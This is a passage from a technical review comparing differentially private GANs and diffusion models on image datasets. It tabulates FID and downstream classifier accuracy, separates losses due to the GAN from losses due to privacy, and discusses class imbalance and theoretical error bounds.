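Bie and colleagues provide the clearest measure of the gap because they trained private and non-private GANs with the same networks and scored them with the same classifier. At ε = 10, their best private GAN trails the non-private one in downstream accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 1, the gaps are 15.7 and 10.4 points.

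### Scores by method and privacy budget

The last column of the table lists who measured each score, often a different group from the one that developed the method. Where a GAN paper tried several classifiers, the table gives the best result. The untuned DPGANs take only one or five discriminator steps per generator step. Ma and Zhang measured the accuracy of the dual-purpose classifier by rerunning its published code. Gong and colleagues used their noisy private validation set to obtain their accuracies.

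| ε | Method | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real images | 1.0 | 99.2% | 1.5 | 92.5% | Bie and colleagues |
| None | Non-private GAN | 3.4 | 97.0% | 16.5 | 79.5% | Bie and colleagues |
| 10 | DPGAN, untuned | 179.2 | 63% | 243.8 | 50% | Chen and colleagues |
| 10 | DPGAN, untuned | 304.9 | 80.1% | 433.4 | 61.0% | Long and colleagues |
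| 10 | DPGAN, benchmark settings | 30.3 | 92.7% | 76.9 | 70.3% | Gong and colleagues |
| 10 | DPGAN, tuned n_D | 18.5 | 93.0% | 85.9 | 71.7% | Bie and colleagues |
| 10 | DPGAN, adaptive n_D | 12.8 | 95.1% | 62.3 | 74.7% | Bie and colleagues |
| 10 | GS-WGAN | 61.3 | 80% | 131.3 | 65% | Chen and colleagues |
| 10 | GS-WGAN | 47.7 | 75.3% | 97.2 | 56.7% | Gong and colleagues |
| 10 | PATE-GAN | 253.6 | 66.7% | 229.3 | 62.2% | Long and colleagues |
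| 10 | G-PATE | 177.2 | 51% | 205.8 | 50% | Chen and colleagues |
| 10 | G-PATE | 150.6 | 80.9% | 171.9 | 69.3% | Long and colleagues |
| 10 | DataLens | 173.5 | 80.7% | 167.7 | 70.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| 10 | Dual-purpose classifier | 54.1 | 84% | 90.8 | 74% | Ma and Zhang |
| 10 | Error feedback | 49.4 | 86% | 83.5 | 74% | Ma and Zhang |
| 1 | DPGAN, untuned | 470.2 | 40.4% | 472.0 | 10.5% | Long and colleagues |
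| 1 | DPGAN, benchmark settings | – | 92.4% | – | 71.8% | Gong and colleagues |
| 1 | DPGAN, tuned n_D | 111.1 | 76.9% | 155.3 | 64.9% | Bie and colleagues |
| 1 | DPGAN, adaptive n_D | 52.6 | 81.3% | 126.4 | 69.1% | Bie and colleagues |
| 1 | GS-WGAN | 489.8 | 14.3% | 587.3 | 16.6% | Long and colleagues |
| 1 | GS-WGAN | – | 72.4% | – | 52.7% | Gong and colleagues |
| 1 | PATE-GAN | 231.5 | 41.7% | 253.2 | 42.2% | Long and colleagues |
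| 1 | G-PATE | 153.4 | 58.8% | 214.8 | 58.1% | Long and colleagues |
| 1 | DataLens | 186.1 | 71.2% | 195.0 | 64.8% | Wang and colleagues |

On MNIST at ε = 10, the best DPGAN beats every other kind of private GAN by at least nine points. On Fashion-MNIST it reaches 74.7%, while the dual-purpose classifier and error feedback both reach 74%. These scores are too close to rank the three methods because the groups used different classifiers.

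At ε = 1, Long and colleagues' runs of GS-WGAN score 14.3% on MNIST and 16.6% on Fashion-MNIST, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Gong and colleagues got 72.4% and 52.7% with the same method, so the lower scores are weak evidence of what GS-WGAN can do. GS-WGAN's stated ε is also open to question. DataLens is the strongest of the older methods at this budget. On Fashion-MNIST it matches a DPGAN with only n_D tuned, but DPGAN with the adaptive schedule scores about four points higher.

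### How much of the loss comes from privacy

The total loss of accuracy, compared with training on real images, has two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{private}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{GAN}})}_{\text{GAN loss}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{GAN}} - A_{\text{private}})}_{\text{privacy loss}}$$

The GAN loss is the drop in accuracy when images from a non-private GAN replace real images, and the privacy loss is the further drop when that GAN is made private. For FID, each loss is a rise instead of a drop, because lower is better. The table below shows these losses using the real images, the non-private GAN and the best private GAN of Bie and colleagues.

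| Dataset | ε | GAN loss, accuracy | Privacy loss, accuracy | GAN loss, FID | Privacy loss, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.2 points | 15.7 points | 2.4 | 49.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 13.0 points | 4.8 points | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 13.0 points | 10.4 points | 15.0 | 109.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, using a GAN lowers accuracy more than making it private does, at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. Removing the privacy guarantee would recover only about a quarter of the accuracy lost at ε = 10. On MNIST, the GAN and privacy contribute almost equally to the loss at ε = 10, but privacy accounts for 88% of it at ε = 1. The loss from the GAN is small on MNIST because digits are easy enough for a non-private GAN to reproduce almost everything a classifier needs.

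This split depends on the quality of the non-private GAN. A better one would make the GAN loss smaller and the privacy loss larger, without changing the total. With the weaker GAN in Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the GAN loss is 15 points and the privacy loss only 4, compared with 2.2 and 1.9 in Bie and colleagues' figures at the same nominal privacy budget. The split is more informative with the stronger baseline, because adding privacy can make a weak GAN only a little worse.

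Bie and colleagues list a private diffusion model that reaches 84.9% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, above even their stronger baseline, the non-private GAN. Much of the GAN's 13-point loss therefore comes from this particular GAN rather than from the use of synthetic images in general.

The large privacy loss on MNIST at ε = 1 is also specific to one set of experiments. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark, DPGAN reached 92.4% at that budget, 11 points above the best result of Bie and colleagues, even though the benchmark uses a smaller δ. The benchmark's classifiers reach 99.7% on real digits, so the total loss is 7.3 points. The benchmark has no non-private GAN, so the share due to privacy is unknown, but it cannot exceed 7.3 points unless a non-private GAN could beat real digits. That limit is less than half of the 15.7 points in the table.

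The benchmark's newer GAN design, larger batches and stronger classifiers could explain its better score, but nobody has tested these changes one at a time. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, the benchmark's lead is smaller (71.8% against 69.1%).

### Why FID makes the damage look worse

Privacy accounts for most of the rise in FID in all four cases. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, it causes 75% of the rise in FID but only 27% of the fall in accuracy. Part of this difference arises because FID is a squared distance, which exaggerates large gaps. Taking square roots before subtracting reduces privacy's share of the FID loss to 57%, still about twice its share of the accuracy loss.

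Most of the remaining difference is probably due to low variety, which worsens FID but matters less for training a classifier. In the benchmark at ε = 10, DPGAN has a recall of 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST, so 98% of the real images have no close match among the generated ones. Its precision is also low, at 0.17, but a classifier trained on its images still recognises 70.3% of real clothes. GS-WGAN's MNIST digits have a recall of only 0.01, yet a classifier trained on them reaches 75.3% accuracy. A classifier seems able to learn most of the differences between classes from a few typical examples of each.

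Two generators can therefore produce images that are about equally useful for classification but look very different. DataLens and the benchmark's DPGAN both reach between 70% and 71% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, but the FID of DataLens is more than twice as high. Accuracy can also improve while FID stays nearly the same. When Long and colleagues raised G-PATE's privacy budget from 1 to 10, its accuracy on MNIST rose by 22 points, but its FID fell only from 153.4 to 150.6.

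Classification accuracy is the better guide if the recipient only wants to train a classifier for the labelled classes. If people will look through the images to find errors in the data or add new labels, FID is the better guide because the missing variety matters a great deal for those tasks.

### Does a larger budget always help?

A larger privacy budget helps when the developer retunes the settings for it. Bie and colleagues tuned settings separately at each budget, and their best accuracy rose by 13.8 points on MNIST and 5.6 on Fashion-MNIST when ε increased from 1 to 10. FID fell by three quarters on MNIST and by half on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy gain on Fashion-MNIST is modest given how much weaker the privacy guarantee is at ε = 10.

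With fixed settings, the gain can vanish. Gong and colleagues train DPGAN with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate at both budgets, so a larger ε only means less noise in each step. By the earlier hand approximation, the noise multiplier is about 18 at ε = 1 and about 2.2 at ε = 10. Despite this eightfold difference, the results hardly change:

| Dataset | How the classifier is chosen | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
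|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Private test set | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | Noisy private validation set | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Private test set | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noisy private validation set | 71.8% | 70.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, whether accuracy rises or falls with a larger privacy budget depends on how the classifier is chosen. The corrected procedure gives a drop of 1.5 points, but this is not evidence that a larger budget reduces accuracy. Bie and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.1 points between repeated runs on this dataset, and the benchmark does not report standard deviations for its own runs. Its DP-MERF results also suggest that chance plays a large part, since accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 70.6% at ε = 0.2 but only 62.2% at both ε = 1 and ε = 10.

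The fixed settings may also prevent DPGAN from using the larger budget well. The best number of discriminator steps per generator step (n_D) depends on the noise level, so a schedule that suits one budget can be wrong for another. The best value also changed during Bie and colleagues' MNIST runs, where n_D = 10 did best early in training but n_D = 50 was far better by the end.

The remaining way to use a larger budget is to train for longer with the same noise. Schwabedal and colleagues tracked the Inception Score of their private GAN on MNIST as training continued and ε grew. With moderate noise, the score rose steeply to a plateau of about 7.2 and stayed there while ε increased roughly tenfold. Reducing the noise did not raise the plateau and mostly shifted the curve towards higher ε, because each step then used more of the budget.

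The plateau is well below the non-private GAN's score, so too few training steps cannot fully explain the gap. One possible cause is the bias from clipping, which longer training does not remove. With too much noise, the score instead started low and kept rising slowly. Extra training still helps in that case, though reducing the noise would help more.

Some noise can improve PATE-GAN. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Ganev (2021) trained it on MNIST after making one digit rare. The class sizes in its output were closer to the real ones at ε = 15 and ε = 5 than without noise, and when the digit was rarest, classifiers trained on the output also did better. Ganev suggests that noise in the teachers' votes keeps the generator from fitting the training data too closely. A GAN trained with DP-SGD instead became steadily worse as ε fell.

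### Which classes lose most

The scores in the main table are averages over ten classes of equal or nearly equal size. Real datasets are rarely so balanced, and overall accuracy can stay high even when a classifier fails completely on a rare class. If nine digits have 5,000 images each and the tenth has 500, a classifier that never recognises the tenth loses only 1.1 points of overall accuracy on test data with the same proportions.

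Ganev's experiments tested this kind of imbalance on images. They compared PATE-GAN with DP-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN whose discriminator trains with DP-SGD:

1. Limit every MNIST class to 5,000 images.
2. Make the digit 8 rare by keeping 10% or 25% of its images, or make it dominant by cutting all the other digits to 10% or 25%. In a third, mixed setting, every class has a different size.
3. Train five generators of each kind at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15 and without privacy, and draw five datasets from each generator.
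4. Count the images of each digit, train a logistic regression classifier on each dataset, and measure its recall on real test images, which here means the share of each digit that it recognises.

As privacy became stronger, DP-WGAN produced more images of the rare digits and fewer of the common ones, while PATE-GAN made the common digits even more common. When only 10% of the 8s remained, PATE-GAN produced none at all. It also produced none without noise, and none at ε = 5 with any number of teachers that Ganev tried, from 1 to 100. The missing 8s are therefore a failure of PATE-GAN itself, and a larger ε would not restore them.

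Apart from the missing digit, PATE-GAN affected the classes more evenly than DP-WGAN did. In the mixed setting, its recall fell slightly and by similar amounts for all digits. DP-WGAN's recall at ε = 15 fell more for the smaller classes, and at ε = 0.5 its classifiers seemed to perform no better than chance. Class size was not the only factor, because when 8 was the dominant digit, recall fell most for digits such as 2, 5 and 9. Ganev attributes this to their resemblance to an 8.

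These results do not show that PATE is generally fairer than DP-SGD. Both programs were designed for tables, and Ganev used them on images without changing their networks or settings. On balanced MNIST at ε = 10, a well-tuned DPGAN reaches 95.1% and PATE-GAN 66.7%, so DP-WGAN probably did badly in part because of its training recipe. A tuned DPGAN might treat rare digits differently, but none of these studies tested one on imbalanced images.

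The distortion of class sizes also matters less for generators that take the class label as an input, such as GS-WGAN and Bie and colleagues' DPGAN, because users choose how many images of each class to produce. They can generate 5,000 images of a rare digit, but the generator has learned that digit from few examples, so the images may be poor or nearly identical. Ganev cites a 2021 study by Cheng and colleagues in which training classifiers on balanced private images could increase the influence of the majority group and reduce accuracy.

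Most of the other evidence comes from tabular data. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* reports that privacy narrows the gap in size between large and small classes in some generators and widens it in others. On census and hospital records, where the smaller class made up 24% and 19.5% of the data, PATE-GAN mostly widened the gap, while PrivBayes, a statistical model without a GAN, narrowed it. With both methods, classifiers' precision (the share of predictions of a class that were right) fell more for the smaller class than for the larger one, even though PrivBayes had made the class sizes more equal.

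In the same study, private classifiers trained directly on the real records also lost more precision on the smaller class, so unequal losses are not limited to synthetic data. Privacy does not cause all of the inequality either. On shopping records with 20 classes, where the smallest class was 1.5% of the size of the largest, classifiers trained on the output of DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN had very low recall for small classes even when the generators used no noise.

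Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, tested a newer private GAN on six financial tables with between 1,000 and 150,000 records. The smaller class made up between 6.7% and 30% of each table. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's recall on the two classes, which is 50% for guessing. Averaged over the six tables, it was:

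| Training data for the classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real records | 67.9% |
| Private GAN design, no noise | 63.7% |
| Private GAN, ε = 10 | 59.7% |
| Private GAN, ε = 5 | 59.7% |
| Private GAN, ε = 1 | 55.5% |

As with images, the GAN and the noise each cause part of the accuracy loss, and raising the privacy budget ε from 5 to 10 brought no improvement on average. At ε = 1, the smaller class's share of the generated records was within 4.3 points of its real share in every table, so a shortage of that class cannot explain the low accuracy. Small datasets were less predictable. In the table with 1,000 borrowers, the smaller class made up 30% of the real records but only 3.5% of those generated at ε = 5, although its share was close to the real value at ε = 1.

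Zuo and colleagues balanced the classes before training by discarding records from the larger one. This improved most of their non-private generators, but at ε = 1, the smallest privacy budget, it lowered the private GAN's balanced accuracy on all six tables, by 1.1% to 5.4%. At ε = 5 and ε = 10 the results were mixed. These were single runs, but a loss at ε = 1 is plausible because DP-SGD needs many records to average out its noise, and balancing discards about 87% of the records in the largest table.

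## Why is the gap so much wider on CIFAR-10?

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and classifiers trained on a private GAN's version of it get most real images wrong. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, a classifier trained on images from DPGAN at ε = 10 is 30.5% accurate, compared with 93.1% for training on the real images and 10% for guessing. The loss from using DPGAN's images is 62.6 points, against 24.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 7.0 on MNIST with the same privacy budget.

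The table covers the two GANs in the benchmark, both trained from scratch on the private images alone. The FID, precision and recall at ε = 1 come from Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), who used the same code in *From Easy to Hard++*.

| Method | ε | FID | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 10 | 138.7 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 30.5% |
| DPGAN | 1 | 187.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 26.2% |
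| GS-WGAN | 10 | 194.4 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 21.3% |
| GS-WGAN | 1 | 259.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 20.4% |

A tenfold larger privacy budget adds only 4.3 points for DPGAN and 0.9 for GS-WGAN. How the benchmark chooses its classifiers matters little here, since choosing them with the test set raises DPGAN's score at ε = 10 to only 32.1%. The problem extends beyond GANs, since the best generator in *From Easy to Hard++* that uses no public images is a diffusion model, and it reaches only 47.0%.

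GS-WGAN's design suits CIFAR-10 particularly badly. The benchmark divides 45,000 training images among 1,000 discriminators, so each learns from only 45 images, four or five per class. GS-WGAN also adds noise to the gradient that the discriminator returns to the generator, and this gradient has one coordinate for every number in the generated image. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, which roughly doubles the norm of the noise at the same noise level, while the clipping limit on the gradient stays the same. DPGAN's noise does not depend on the number of pixels in this way, so its low score needs another explanation.

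### How much of the loss comes from privacy?

Separating the part of the 62.6-point gap due to the GAN from the part due to privacy would require results from the same GAN trained without privacy. The benchmark does not include these, and Bie and colleagues ran their paired experiments on other datasets. Two studies of ordinary GANs give indirect evidence.

*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained one non-private GAN on CIFAR-10 and used its images to test many classifiers trained on the real training images. Each classifier's accuracy on the generated images was close to its accuracy on real test images. Predicting that the two would be equal gave an R² of 0.804, where 1 is a perfect fit. Generated images with wrong labels or unrecognisable objects would not produce such a match.

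That study tested classifiers on generated images, whereas downstream accuracy is measured by training classifiers on them. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) trained classifiers on generated images, but mixed them with real ones. A classifier trained on 50,000 GAN images and 2,500 real ones was more accurate than one trained on 5,000 real images. The GAN had learned from the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so its images evidently carried useful information about real images outside the 2,500.

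Ordinary GANs can therefore capture much of what distinguishes the ten classes, and privacy probably causes most of DPGAN's accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, using a GAN reduced accuracy more than making it private did. However, neither study reports the accuracy of a classifier trained only on GAN images, so there isn't enough evidence to estimate how much of the CIFAR-10 loss comes from using a GAN and how much from privacy.

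The networks differ too. The 2021 study used BigGAN, a large image GAN, and randomly altered its training images. The benchmark's DPGAN has a BigGAN generator of only 3.8 million parameters, and the 2018 study used an older design, SNGAN. Some of DPGAN's loss may come from its smaller network or from poor tuning. At ε = 10, the tuned DPGAN of Bie and colleagues scored 2.4 points higher than the benchmark's on MNIST and 4.4 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. Even if tuning helped several times as much on CIFAR-10, most of the loss there would remain.

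### Colour, classes and noise

The benchmark ran DPGAN on seven datasets at ε = 10, with the colour images all shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Accuracies on datasets with two, ten and a hundred classes are hard to compare directly, so the last column of the table shows how far DPGAN's images take a classifier from guessing towards the accuracy it would reach with real images:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{private}} - A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{guess}}}$$

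| Dataset | Training images | Classes | FID | Recall | Accuracy, DPGAN | Accuracy, real images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,000 | 10 | 30.3 | 0.22 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55,000 | 10 | 76.9 | 0.02 | 70.3% | 94.5% | 71% |
| CelebA | 145,064 | 2 | 31.7 | 0.05 | 89.2% | 97.7% | 82% |
| Camelyon | 269,538 | 2 | 66.9 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 87.7% | 79% |
| EuroSAT | 21,000 | 10 | 222.4 | 0.00 | 38.2% | 97.5% | 32% |
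| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 10 | 138.7 | 0.01 | 30.5% | 93.1% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 100 | 181.0 | 0.00 | 1.7% | 74.6% | 1% |

Colour and resolution cannot explain the wider gap on CIFAR-10. CelebA's faces and Camelyon's tissue images have the same size and number of colour channels as CIFAR-10's images, and DPGAN keeps about 80% of the possible gain on both. Having ten classes cannot alone explain the gap either, because MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also have ten.

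CelebA and Camelyon have many more images than CIFAR-10, which makes private training easier. With a batch size of 4,096, each image in a larger dataset enters a smaller share of the batches, so the same ε needs less noise per step. The benchmark also trains for more steps on CelebA. The signal can grow with the number of steps T, while the noise grows with σ√T, so √T/σ roughly measures how well training can average out the noise. The noise multipliers below come from the hand approximation used earlier.

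| Run | σ | Steps T | √T/σ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 10 | 2.2 | 2,196 | 21 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | 2.4 | 1,830 | 18 | 138.7 |
| CelebA, ε = 10 | 1.3 | 3,974 | 49 | 31.7 |
| CelebA, ε = 1 | 9.7 | 3,974 | 6 | 112.5 |

CIFAR-10 and MNIST have almost the same ratio, so the amount of noise cannot explain the difference between them. CelebA's ratio at ε = 10 is nearly three times CIFAR-10's, which probably helps. But at ε = 1 CelebA's ratio is only about a third of CIFAR-10's at ε = 10, and DPGAN still produces better faces than animals and vehicles. FID values from different datasets are only loosely comparable, but accuracy shows the same pattern. On CelebA at ε = 1 it is 77.9%, or 58% of the possible gain.

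### Too much variety within each class

At ε = 10, DPGAN's CIFAR-10 images mostly resemble real ones (precision 0.67) but cover almost none of the dataset's variety (recall 0.01). (The text of *From Easy to Hard++* attributes the 0.67 to GS-WGAN, but its table and the benchmark both attribute it to DPGAN.) Raising ε from 1 to 10 increased precision from 0.26 to 0.67 but barely changed recall. Classification accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, so more realistic images helped little without more variety.

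Low recall does less damage on other datasets. Recall is 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.05 on CelebA, but classifiers trained on DPGAN's images do far better there than on CIFAR-10, probably because the images within a class are more alike. Most pairs of trousers in Fashion-MNIST have the same outline and position, so a classifier can learn most of what it needs from a few examples. A CIFAR-10 aeroplane may be on a runway or in the sky, seen from the side or from below, and a classifier trained on only a few kinds of aeroplane will miss the rest.

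Individual CIFAR-10 images are slightly less complex than CelebA images on two measures. *From Easy to Hard++* measured the spread of brightness values within each image (entropy) and the richness of its edges and patterns (texture complexity). CelebA scored 1.336 for entropy against CIFAR-10's 1.243, and 2.363 for texture against 2.169. But CelebA's faces share a layout, with eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same places.

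A shared layout should also help DP-SGD. When the real images in a batch look alike, their gradients tend to point in similar directions, so they cancel less and the same amount of noise hides less of their sum. This mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark does not measure gradient directions. *From Easy to Hard++* makes the related observation that training first on noisy averages of the private images works mainly when many of those images look similar. An average of many faces is still recognisable as a face, but an average of many aeroplanes or dogs is mostly a blur.

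CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 450 per class, and DPGAN's accuracy of 1.7% is close to the 1% expected from guessing. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, is harder to explain. Accuracy is higher on EuroSAT than on CIFAR-10, although its FID is much worse and the dataset is less than half as large. Colour and coarse texture may be enough to separate some of its classes, such as forests and rivers, even in poor images.

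The datasets differ in several ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of variety. A cleaner test would be to train the same DPGAN on two CIFAR-10 classes, or on CelebA cut down to 4,500 faces of each gender.

### Do larger networks help?

Larger GANs did not consistently achieve better FID or accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Gong and colleagues compared models with 3.8, 6.6, 10.0, 14.3 and 19.4 million parameters at ε = 10. This result gives little support to the idea that a generator produces too few kinds of image because it is too small.

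They point out that GANs are prone to unstable training and mode collapse even without privacy, and that a larger model receives more noise in total. In DPGAN, however, only the discriminator receives noise, so enlarging the generator alone adds none. It may still worsen the imbalance between the two networks, because the generator already has the advantage. The test also doesn't show whether a larger GAN would improve with settings chosen for it. Gong and colleagues found that larger batches helped a large diffusion model, and a large GAN might likewise need bigger batches or more discriminator steps per generator step.

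### CelebA at higher resolutions

CelebA also allows a test of image size with the same faces and labels. The results are for ε = 10.

| Image size | DPGAN, FID | DPGAN, accuracy | GS-WGAN, FID | GS-WGAN, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 31.7 | 89.2% | 290.0 | 61.5% |
| 64 × 64 | 395.0 | 61.8% | 433.6 | 61.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 320.2 | 39.9% | 383.2 | 61.4% |

GS-WGAN's accuracy hardly changes with resolution, which probably means that the classifier learns nothing from its images. A classifier that always predicts the more common gender has an accuracy equal to that gender's share of the test set, and the repeated scores between 61.4% and 61.8% suggest that this share is about 61%. DPGAN's 61.8% at 64 × 64 is then no better than always predicting the more common gender. Its 39.9% at 128 × 128 is close to the share of the less common gender, as if the classifier predicted that gender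 nearly every time. The drop therefore does not show that the larger images contain less information, since the smaller ones contained almost none.

Gong and colleagues explain that larger images have more complex structure, need more precise gradients, and require a larger network or more updates. But the collapse at 64 × 64 is partly due to the settings. Lin and colleagues, who developed DPAF, ran the tuned DPGAN of Bie and colleagues at that size and the same ε, and DPGAN reached 71.4%. Higher resolution makes private training harder, but it does not explain the low score on CIFAR-10, whose images are as small as the faces on which DPGAN succeeds.

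### What theory says about high dimensions

Mathematicians have also studied how accurate private synthetic data can be, whatever method generates it. They often measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each dataset is a pile of earth spread over its points, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. When this distance is small, the two datasets give similar averages for every quantity that changes gradually from point to point.

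An image made of d numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2022), in *Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data*, gave a private algorithm whose error for n points is about n^(−1/d), and proved that no private method can do substantially better on every dataset. *Algorithmically Effective Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2023) achieved the same rate with the effect of ε included. For d ≥ 2, the error is of the order

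$$(\varepsilon n)^{-1/d}$$

A simple private method shows why dimension matters so much. It divides the cube into cells, counts the points in each, adds noise to the counts, and generates new points to match. Small cells give precise positions, but each must contain several points for its count to stand out from the noise. With 60,000 points in two dimensions, a grid of 100 × 100 cells has six points per cell on average. In ten dimensions, halving every side gives 1,024 cells with about 59 points each, but halving again gives over a million cells, most of them empty. In 784 dimensions, halving every side just once gives about 10²³⁶ cells.

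The table gives the formula's value for 60,000 points. These values leave out constant factors, so they show a trend but do not predict actual errors.

| Dimensions | Error, ε = 1 | Error, ε = 10 | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.0013 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1,024 times |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.986 | 0.983 | About 10²³⁶ times |

If the distance between two images is the largest difference at any one pixel, no two images are more than 1 apart. A program that ignores the private data and always outputs uniform mid-grey is then never more than 0.5 from any image, so an error of 0.98 is worthless as a guarantee. *Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (He, 2026) notes that d must be at most about log n for the rate to be meaningful. For 60,000 points, the natural logarithm is 11.

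Dimension causes the same problem without privacy. A non-private program could copy its training data exactly, so a fairer question is how well 60,000 random images represent the distribution they come from. In the worst case, the error in that representation also shrinks only as n^(−1/d), apart from a logarithmic factor in two dimensions, so the ε = 1 column applies to both private and non-private training. Boedihardjo and colleagues observe that random points in the cube are about this far apart on average, and that moving points by a similar distance is enough to make them private. At a fixed ε, the theory therefore predicts that in the worst case both kinds of training will fail as the dimension grows, but not that private training will get worse relative to non-private training.

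As He describes it, Ullman and Vadhan proved that no private algorithm with a practical running time can always produce synthetic records that preserve all two-way marginals. Each record is a list of yes-or-no values, and a two-way marginal is the share of records with a given pair of values, such as two particular pixels both being white. A black-and-white MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

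This is consistent with the efficient algorithms with error (εn)^(−1/d), because in high dimensions that error is too large to preserve the marginals accurately. But the theorem only implies that each fast algorithm fails on some dataset, so photographs may not be among the hard cases.

Worst-case theory explains very little of the measured gap between datasets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same number of images and pixels, so their bounds are identical, yet DPGAN's accuracy is 22 points higher on MNIST. CIFAR-10 and the small CelebA faces both have 3,072 dimensions. CelebA has more images, which lowers its bound by only 0.04%, but DPGAN's FID is more than four times as high on CIFAR-10. The bound also barely depends on ε at this dimension, yet the FID on CelebA falls from 112.5 to 31.7 when ε rises from 1 to 10.

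He's own result brings the theory closer to these experiments by taking the structure of the data into account. Suppose the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the dataset grows only as r^(−s), for some s between 2 and d. The number s is then the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. He's algorithm divides the cube more finely only where noisy counts show many points, and its error shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

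$$(\varepsilon n)^{-1/s}$$

The number of pixels no longer appears in the exponent. With 60,000 images and ε = 10, this expression is 0.26 for s = 10 and 0.64 for s = 30. If CIFAR-10 photographs vary in more ways than digits or centred faces do, they should be harder to imitate privately, which agrees with the evidence on variety. Testing this explanation would require estimating s for each dataset.

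Even then, the theorem could not predict DPGAN's scores, because it applies to a different algorithm and measures distances between pixels, whereas FID compares features from a neural network. Its full bound also contains a factor of d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for an MNIST digit, while two such digits can be at most 28 apart in the straight-line distance that He uses.

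## Do other private generators lose less than GANs?

Private diffusion models lose much less than GANs at ε = 10. Classifiers trained on images from FETA-Pro, a diffusion model introduced in *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong et al., January 2026), reach 88.1% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.3% and 30.5% for DPGAN in the same test. Neither generator uses public images. At ε = 1, the advantage depends on how the diffusion model is trained. If only a classifier is needed, training it directly with DP-SGD can work even better.

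### A single network that removes noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise to a real image, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, were the first to train such a model with DP-SGD, and they call the method DPDM. For a training image x, the loss is

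$$\ell(x) = \lambda(s)\,\| F(x + s\,n,\; s) - x \|_2^2$$

where F is the network, n is random Gaussian noise, s is the strength of that noise, and λ(s) is a weight. Training draws new values of n and s each time. This noise is part of every diffusion model and does nothing for privacy, which comes from the separate noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients.

In DPGAN, privacy noise weakens the discriminator while the generator keeps changing the images that the discriminator has to recognise. A diffusion model has only one network, and its task stays the same throughout training, so its gradients are more likely to keep a useful direction long enough for the privacy noise to average out. It also has no ratio of discriminator to generator steps to tune.

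Dockhorn and colleagues argue that a single denoising step is also easier to learn than a GAN's mapping from random numbers to a finished image. They trained both kinds of model on two-dimensional points and found that the denoiser's output changed much less sharply with its input than the GAN generator's did. A simpler function should suit private training, where the privacy budget limits the number of training steps, but this comparison used only toy data.

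Adding a little fresh noise during image generation also helps, because later steps can correct earlier errors. On MNIST at ε = 1, it lowered FID from 50.4 to 34.2 and left downstream accuracy at 94.9%.

The loss for one image varies greatly with the noise drawn for it. Non-private training averages out this variation over many steps, but in private training every step uses some of the budget. DPDM instead draws K noise samples for each image and averages their losses before clipping, a technique called noise multiplicity:

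$$\tilde{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda(s_k)\,\| F(x + s_k n_k,\; s_k) - x \|_2^2$$

The image still contributes only one gradient of length at most C, so ε does not change. The variance from the random draws falls in proportion to 1/K, but a larger K requires more computation. On MNIST at ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 lowered FID from 76.9 to 34.8 and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%.

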